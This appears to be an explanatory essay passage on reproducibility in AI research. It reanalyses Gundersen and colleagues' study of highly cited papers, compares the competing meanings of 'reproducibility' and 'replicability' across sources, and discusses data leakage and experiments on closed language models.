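If documentation matters as much as Gundersen believes, R4 Experiment papers should be easier to reproduce than R3 Data papers. To test this, Gundersen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed new data or special hardware, so the team rejected them, which left no R1 Description or R2 Code papers. Of the remaining 22, seven had public code and data, and 15 had only public data. The team did not contact the original authors and spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each paper.

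The team counted one method run on one data set as one experiment, so a paper could contain as many as 68. They marked each completed experiment as identical (outcome reproducible), consistent (analysis reproducible) or failed. A paper counted as a success if all its completed experiments were identical or consistent, as a partial success if only some were, and as a failure if none were. If they completed no experiments, the paper had no result.

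| Type | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 Experiment | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 (86%) |
| R3 Data | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 (33%) |

The gap is wide but comes from a small sample. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06 when comparing 6 of 7 with 5 of 15, and about 0.004 when comparing only full successes (5 of 7 with 1 of 15). The second value is below the strict threshold of 0.005 that Gundersen and Kjensmo recommended in 2018.

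A paper could count as a full success, however, even if the team did not complete all its experiments. The team completed every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, none of which had shared code. One R4 Experiment paper counts as a full success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and got a consistent result. An R3 Data paper with 68 experiments counts as a partial success, with one consistent result and seven failures.

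Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the comparison. About 20 of the 45 completed experiments matched in the R4 Experiment papers (44%), against 41 of 74 in the R3 Data papers (55%). The reversal is due to two papers, an R4 Experiment paper in which none of the 24 completed experiments matched and an R3 Data paper in which 34 of 46 did. Without them, 20 of 21 experiments matched in the R4 Experiment papers, against 7 of 28 in the R3 Data papers. Sharing code probably does help a great deal, but the 86% and 33% figures are unreliable.

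Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that poorly documented data does more harm than poorly documented code, as long as the authors share the code. The evidence for this is weaker, because most of the code problems they list can occur only in papers with public code, and the team reproduced nearly all of those, so the problems were bound to look harmless. In their statistical model, unspecified random seeds are even one of the strongest signs that a paper will reproduce. They fitted the model to 20 kinds of problem in 22 papers and held out no papers to test it.

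The papers also predate the reproducibility checklists that the main AI conferences now use, and highly cited work may be better than average, so the overall success rate of 50% could be too low or too high. The study covers two of the 2021 scheme's four documentation types and does not use the interpretation degree. Its "identical" label may also be looser than "outcome reproducible". The team recorded about 18 identical results in R3 Data papers, for which it had to write its own code. Authors rarely share their outcomes, so the team probably compared its results with the figures printed in the papers.

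### A structure for automated reproduction

Forty hours was too short for most of the papers, which is one reason to automate the work. Gundersen had automation in mind when he wrote the essay. He mentions Yolanda Gil's challenge to the AI community to develop an AI that could co-author a scientific paper by 2040, and argues that the scientific method first has to be put in a form that computers can execute. Snelleman and colleagues propose such a form for reproduction, based on the 2021 definition. They represent a study as a graph that links each hypothesis to the experiments that test it, and each experiment to its input data, method, outcomes, analyses and interpretations. An automated system's score would be the share of the graph that it could reproduce. To make this measurable, they hold the interpretations more or less fixed and rely on the original authors' own tests, which seems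 to leave little room for interpretation reproducible results. They tried Gemini 2.5 Pro on 20 papers. The papers' authors mostly approved of its descriptions of the experiments, but 69.6% of the individual result values were wrong or missing. The model had particular trouble with results that appeared only in graphs and diagrams. A system would need the result values to check its own output. Snelleman and colleagues have not yet tested whether a system can reproduce a study from its graph.

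## How Gundersen's definitions differ from other terminologies

Gundersen developed the 2021 definition by comparing 34 earlier ones from fields including geophysics, chemistry and psychology. Many researchers use two words, "reproducibility" and "replicability", but disagree about which means what. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites a survey at a parallel computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell these two words and "repeatability" apart. Gundersen uses "reproducibility" for both reproducibility and replicability.

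### Eleven features of an experiment

To compare the definitions, Gundersen splits an experiment into eleven features: the investigators, scientific theory, hypothesis, experimental procedure, implementation, ancillary software, hardware, data, outcome, analysis and interpretation. In an appendix to the online version of the essay, he codes each feature for each definition as 2 if it stays the same in the second experiment, 1 if it is similar, 0 if different and −1 if the source doesn't specify it. The fewer features a definition keeps the same, the more general Gundersen considers it.

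The geophysicist Jon Claerbout and his co-author Karrenbach gave one of the earliest definitions in 1992. They wanted authors to attach a button to every figure caption that would recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs. Gundersen codes eight features of this definition as the same and uses the code 0, for different, for the other three (the investigators, ancillary software and hardware). But Claerbout and Karrenbach set no restriction on the computer, as Gundersen's notes acknowledge, so the code 0 covers both "must differ" and "may differ". The distinction is important because Gundersen requires some difference between the original experiment and the reproduction.

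Counting features also gives odd results when the definitions come from different sources. The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines repeatability as measuring again with the same people, procedure and equipment in the same place. Gundersen codes only four of its features as the same, mainly because the vocabulary doesn't mention hypotheses or interpretations. Method reproducible, R3 (2018), also has four features coded as the same, although it involves a new team, new code and new data. The count works better for comparing terms from a single source, which is how Gundersen uses it to support the claim that repeatability is the least general term.

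The appendix also seems to contain several slips. It swaps the definitions that Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis give for "methods reproducibility" and "results reproducibility". It combines labels from one version of the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions with text from the next. It codes "full replication", a term from a 2011 paper by the biostatistician Roger Peng, as a rerun of shared code on shared data, although a quotation in the same appendix contrasts full independent replication with reproducibility. Gundersen even codes the outcome of experiment reproducible, R1 (2018), as unspecified, although in the 2018 paper, the numbers were expected to match exactly.

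Four of the seven sources that define both reproducibility and replication make replication the more general term. Gundersen calls this the consensus, though a close one, but it depends on a recent change by one of the four, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM had swapped its two definitions about six months before the journal accepted the essay. Under ACM's earlier definitions, reproducibility would have been the more general term in four of the seven sources.

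### Who means what

In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, Plesser (2018) contrasts Claerbout's terms with the older usage of the experimental sciences. Chemists measured a method's repeatability by how much its results varied within one laboratory session, and its reproducibility by how much they varied between laboratories. Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, and he and Karrenbach wrote that judging reproducibility no longer required an expert because "a clerk can do it". He used "replicating" for writing new software from the published description.

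Peng and two colleagues kept roughly this order for epidemiology in 2006. They used reproducibility for independent investigators analysing the original data, and replication for investigators collecting their own data with their own methods and instruments. In 2009 the machine learning researcher Chris Drummond used the words the other way round, with replicability for repeating an experiment unchanged and reproducibility for getting the same result from a changed experiment. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?* (2018), many authors in computational modelling then switched too.

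ACM, which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed, has swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability". According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), it did so because the National Information Standards Organization had recommended that it bring its usage into line with other sciences. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each collect their own data.

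| | Rerunning the original code on the original data | Following the same procedure with new code or new data | Testing the hypothesis with a different experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claerbout and Karrenbach | Reproducibility | Replication | None |
| Peng and colleagues | Reproducibility | Replication | Replication |
| Drummond | Replicability | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Goodman and colleagues | Methods reproducibility | Results reproducibility | None |
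| ACM, until May 2020 | Replicability | Reproducibility | None |
| ACM, since May 2020 | Reproducibility | Replicability | None |
| National Academies | Reproducibility | Replicability, if the data are new | Replicability |
| Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) | Experiment reproducible | Data reproducible or method reproducible | None |
| Gundersen (2021) | R4 Experiment | R1 Description, R2 Code or R3 Data | Corroboration |

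Goodman and colleagues also use a third term, "inferential reproducibility", for drawing the same conclusion from either a new study or a reanalysis of the original one, so it doesn't fit in any single column.

Goodman's scheme and Gundersen and Kjensmo's use the word "method" for different kinds of reproducibility. Goodman's methods reproducibility means repeating the original procedures exactly, with the same data. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024) interprets it for computational work as "using the same code on the same data source". It therefore matches Gundersen and Kjensmo's experiment reproducible, R1 (2018). Their method reproducible, R3, is at the other end of their scale, because only the AI method stays the same.

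ACM's exchange of terms also makes its badges easy to misread. Before May 15, 2020, a "Results Reproduced" badge meant that another team had obtained the result with its own code and data. A badge with the same words now means that the team used the original authors' materials. ACM marks new badges with a version number and is adding the badge history to its citation pages, but it won't alter documents that already carry a badge. Prabhu and Fox (2020), in *Reproducible Workflow*, sensibly suggest avoiding the problem by describing whether the team and the experimental setup were the same or different.

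Some of the disagreements would remain even if everybody used the same words. A team that writes new code for the old data has achieved neither reproducibility nor replicability as the National Academies define them, since reproducibility requires the original code and replicability requires new data. Plesser describes a case where this kind of gap caused trouble. Patil, Peng and Leek defined reproducibility as requiring the original code, but then wrote that an independent group's new code had "reproduced" the results of a study whose shared code and data were incomplete or wrong. Gundersen and Kjensmo's term "data reproducible", R2 (2018), covers new code run on the original data.

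The meaning of "data" also varies between fields. In machine learning, the data are what the program receives, such as images of digits, whereas in epidemiology they are what the study produces, so Gundersen codes them as the outcome. A team that reanalyses an epidemiologist's data and draws the same conclusion has achieved reproducibility in Peng's 2006 sense. The reanalysis doesn't meet Gundersen's 2021 definition, which requires the team to conduct the experiment again, but it otherwise resembles interpretation reproducibility, with the same outcome and a different analysis.

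The definitions also differ in how closely results must match. The National Academies committee usually expects identical numbers from a rerun, but allows an accepted range of variation once researchers understand the numerical reasons for it. Gundersen only requires the conclusion to hold. If a second team's convolutional network reached 90% accuracy instead of 99% and still beat the dense network, the result could be analysis reproducible, but the committee would probably want an explanation for the nine-point difference.

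### Does a reproduction support the hypothesis?

The last column of the table rests on an argument about evidence. Gundersen holds that researchers reproduce experiments but can only corroborate hypotheses and theories, meaning that they support them with new evidence. His example is general relativity, which physicists tested through separate hypotheses, such as that the Sun deflects light and that galaxies act as lenses. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

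1. A reproducibility experiment is the same experiment conducted again.
2. Conducting the same experiment again adds no new evidence for the hypothesis.
3. So a successful reproduction increases trust in the experiment's result, but not belief in the hypothesis.

The second premise is hard to accept as it stands. Gundersen uses "result" to mean the conclusion drawn from the experiment, namely that the evidence supports the hypothesis. If a second team makes that conclusion more trustworthy, it would be strange if no one became more confident in the hypothesis.

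Some invented numbers, which are not Gundersen's, show the problem. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true before anyone tests it. An experiment gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one positive result, the probability that the hypothesis is true is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

Now a second team conducts the experiment and also gets a positive result. If its errors are independent of the first team's, the probability rises to

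(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.88

If the two teams share every source of error, the second result is certain to match the first, and the probability stays at 0.73. If the second experiment copies the first one's result half of the time and is independent otherwise, a matching result raises the probability to about 0.79. If the errors are independent and the second result is negative, the probability falls to about 0.43.

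Premise 2 therefore holds when the errors are fully shared, as when someone reruns a deterministic program on identical equipment, which Gundersen calls repeatability anyway. The premise fails when a team writes new code and collects new data, because a bug in the first program or a quirk of the first data set is unlikely to recur. Gundersen seems to accept this when he writes elsewhere in the essay that more variation in the conditions makes the conclusion more certain.

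A weaker version of the argument still holds, because every faithful reproduction repeats the original design, including any flaws. If error rates on MNIST are a poor measure of how well a network reads handwriting, a hundred teams can follow the same procedure and all be misled, while a different kind of experiment might reveal the mistake. Reproduction and corroboration both provide evidence for the hypothesis, but they guard against different errors.

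The border between them is also unclear. In *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) adopt Gundersen's distinction but classify method reproducible (R3) as corroboration, although Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) defined it as a degree of reproducibility. Their classification is reasonable given the numbers above.

Drummond's view fits the numbers better. He argued that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first. His example is the finite speed of light, which Bradley confirmed with an experiment that had little in common with the original. Drummond thought the scientific community would not have accepted the claim from a mere repeat of the original experiment.

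When an experiment differs greatly from the original, its failure is hard to interpret. In his appendix, Gundersen quotes Nosek and Lakens's observation that when a replication with a new design finds nothing, researchers can blame the design and rarely question the original claim. Drummond also thought that the field shouldn't focus on collecting code so that others can rerun it. Plesser agrees with Drummond's vocabulary but disagrees about collecting code, because preserved code and data help researchers find out why a rerun failed.

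### A scheme with five kinds of validation

Like Drummond, Desai and colleagues prefer studies that differ from the original, and they rank studies on that basis. In the 2025 version of their paper, they adapt Gundersen's breakdown of an experiment to define five kinds of study, in increasing order of rigour.

- **Repeatability:** the original team gets consistent results under the same conditions.
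- **Dependent reproducibility:** outsiders use the original code and data, and check that the implementation is correct.
- **Independent reproducibility:** outsiders reimplement the experiment from its published description, and also check its correctness.
- **Direct replicability:** outsiders keep the design but deliberately change the implementation, for instance the data set or the statistical analysis.
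- **Conceptual replicability:** outsiders test the same hypothesis with a new design.

Desai and colleagues use "external repeatability" for cases where outsiders rerun the code without checking it, and they give this no more weight than a rerun by the original team. Gundersen also gives such a rerun little weight, but he wants something about the experiment to change, while Desai and colleagues want somebody to read the code.

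The two schemes can be combined. For example, an independent reproduction could be outcome, analysis or interpretation reproducible. But their terms conflict when a different experiment tests the same hypothesis. Gundersen calls this corroboration, while Desai and colleagues call it conceptual replicability and reserve "corroboration" for gathering support for a theory from several studies.

Independent reproducibility and direct replicability can be hard to tell apart, because both can involve new code and new data and they differ in whether the team meant to change the experiment. Translating a program from one machine learning library to another still counts as reproduction. Gundersen's types depend instead on documentation, which is easier to establish afterwards than a team's intentions.

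Desai and colleagues also say that findings from higher levels should generally take precedence when studies conflict. This rule works well when a new design succeeds after a rerun has failed for lack of the original data, but less well when the new design fails, for the reason Nosek and Lakens give.

One example from Desai and colleagues closely resembles the case of a hospital that tries out another hospital's program. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia, and the best scored 0.931 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Performance dropped significantly at other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital a patient came from with more than 99.95% accuracy, and had used differences in how common the disease was at each. Desai and colleagues class this as a failure of direct replicability. In Gundersen's scheme, a second team with the program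 but not the original data would be doing an R2 Code experiment. But Zech and colleagues were testing their own networks, so the study doesn't meet the requirement of an independent team in either scheme.

### A retracted brain-scan study

The schemes disagree most clearly about a study that gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2017 Just and colleagues reported that a program could identify people with suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy. They published their code and part of their data. According to Desai and colleagues, Verstynen and Kording (2023) found that the held-out test data had influenced the choice of features (the measurements the program used to classify people). Because the test data had helped shape the program, 91% was a substantial overestimate, and the paper was eventually retracted.

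If a second team had the complete data and ran the original code on a different computer, it could well get the same label for every person, the same 91% and, if it trusted the analysis, the same conclusion. As the 2021 essay is worded, this would be OR4, a successful reproduction with an identical outcome. The National Academies committee would also call the study reproducible, but it warns that rerunning faulty code gives results that are "consistent but still incorrect". Desai and colleagues would call the study a failed reproduction, because correcting the flaw changes the conclusion.

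Gundersen has since moved towards their position. In a review of sources of irreproducibility, Gundersen and colleagues call a matching outcome reproducible "given that the analysis and conclusion of the original investigation are sound", a condition that the brain-scan study would not meet. They go further in the 2025 replication study, writing that unless the second team checks and understands the code, its results may not reflect a true finding even for the data sets in question, because the code may not do what the article describes and the ancillary software may contain errors. They consider running a self-contained package and getting the published numbers to be repeatability, not reproducibility.

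This is a better position than the essay's, but the O, A and I labels cannot record whether anyone checked the code. Desai and colleagues' verdict also loses information, since a reader can't tell from "failed" whether the code gave different numbers or gave the published numbers through an unsound analysis. It would be clearer to report both that the outcome matched and that the analysis was unsound.

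Their verdict also depends on treating the leak as a fault in the implementation. They say reproducibility doesn't assess whether a design is appropriate, which they leave to replicability. If a paper describes a procedure that leaks test data, and the code follows that description, the fault is in the design. A team that reimplemented the procedure from the text would then reproduce the leak too.

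Desai and colleagues cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) that found 294 studies affected by such leaks in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, correcting the leaks removed any substantive advantage of complex machine learning models over decades-old statistical models.

### Experiments on closed language models

At the end of the 2025 study, Gundersen and colleagues call research on closed language models a worrisome trend, because its results could be almost impossible to reproduce independently. Nobody outside the company that built a closed model can check its code or training data, so outsiders can't investigate exactly what causes an effect, such as an ability that seems to emerge as models grow.

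Desai and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that outsiders often lack the computing power to reproduce the training of a large model, even with full documentation. They propose conceptual replicability instead, and count public benchmarks and leaderboards as examples, since these let people test claims about a model's abilities without access to its workings.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different hypotheses. A benchmark can test whether a model solves a certain kind of problem, but it can't show that a particular training method gave the model that ability, which is the sort of causal claim Gundersen and colleagues have in mind. Also, not every benchmark result is a conceptual replication. If a company has published its model's score on a test and an outsider runs the same test, the design hasn't changed.

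Gundersen's types are also hard to apply to studies of closed models. Researchers who send questions to a closed model can publish their questions, their code and every answer. Their study qualifies as R4 Experiment if the model counts as ancillary software, but if the model is the AI program under study, its code and training data are missing. Gundersen doesn't settle which it is in the 2021 essay. The company could also withdraw the model before a second team tries to reproduce the study.

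### Who uses Gundersen's terms

In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues adopt Gundersen's 2021 degrees and types, and sort nine barriers to reproducibility under the four types. They relate the types to Goodman's methods reproducibility and the degrees to Goodman's other two terms. They also loosen the outcome degree to include an "adequately similar" outcome, which makes outcome reproducible harder to distinguish from analysis reproducible.

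Gundersen's definitions have been described as widely accepted in machine learning, which seems overstated. ACM and the National Academies still use both "reproducibility" and "replicability", as do Albertoni and colleagues, who otherwise borrow from Gundersen. Hernández González and Colom add separate definitions of experimental, statistical and computational reproducibility to the 2018 degrees. Outside AI, *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (2025) describes definitions that still contradict each other and many authors who treat the two words as synonyms.

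The outcome, analysis and interpretation degrees also appear in cancer research. *A seven‐step guide to spatial, agent‐based modelling of tumour evolution* (2024) recommends that modellers aim for "the highest standard of outcome reproducibility". Outcome reproducibility is the least general of Gundersen's degrees, but the advice is sound for a simulation that should run identically on any suitable machine. This is because an exact match is a strict test of the software, even if it adds little evidence about tumours.
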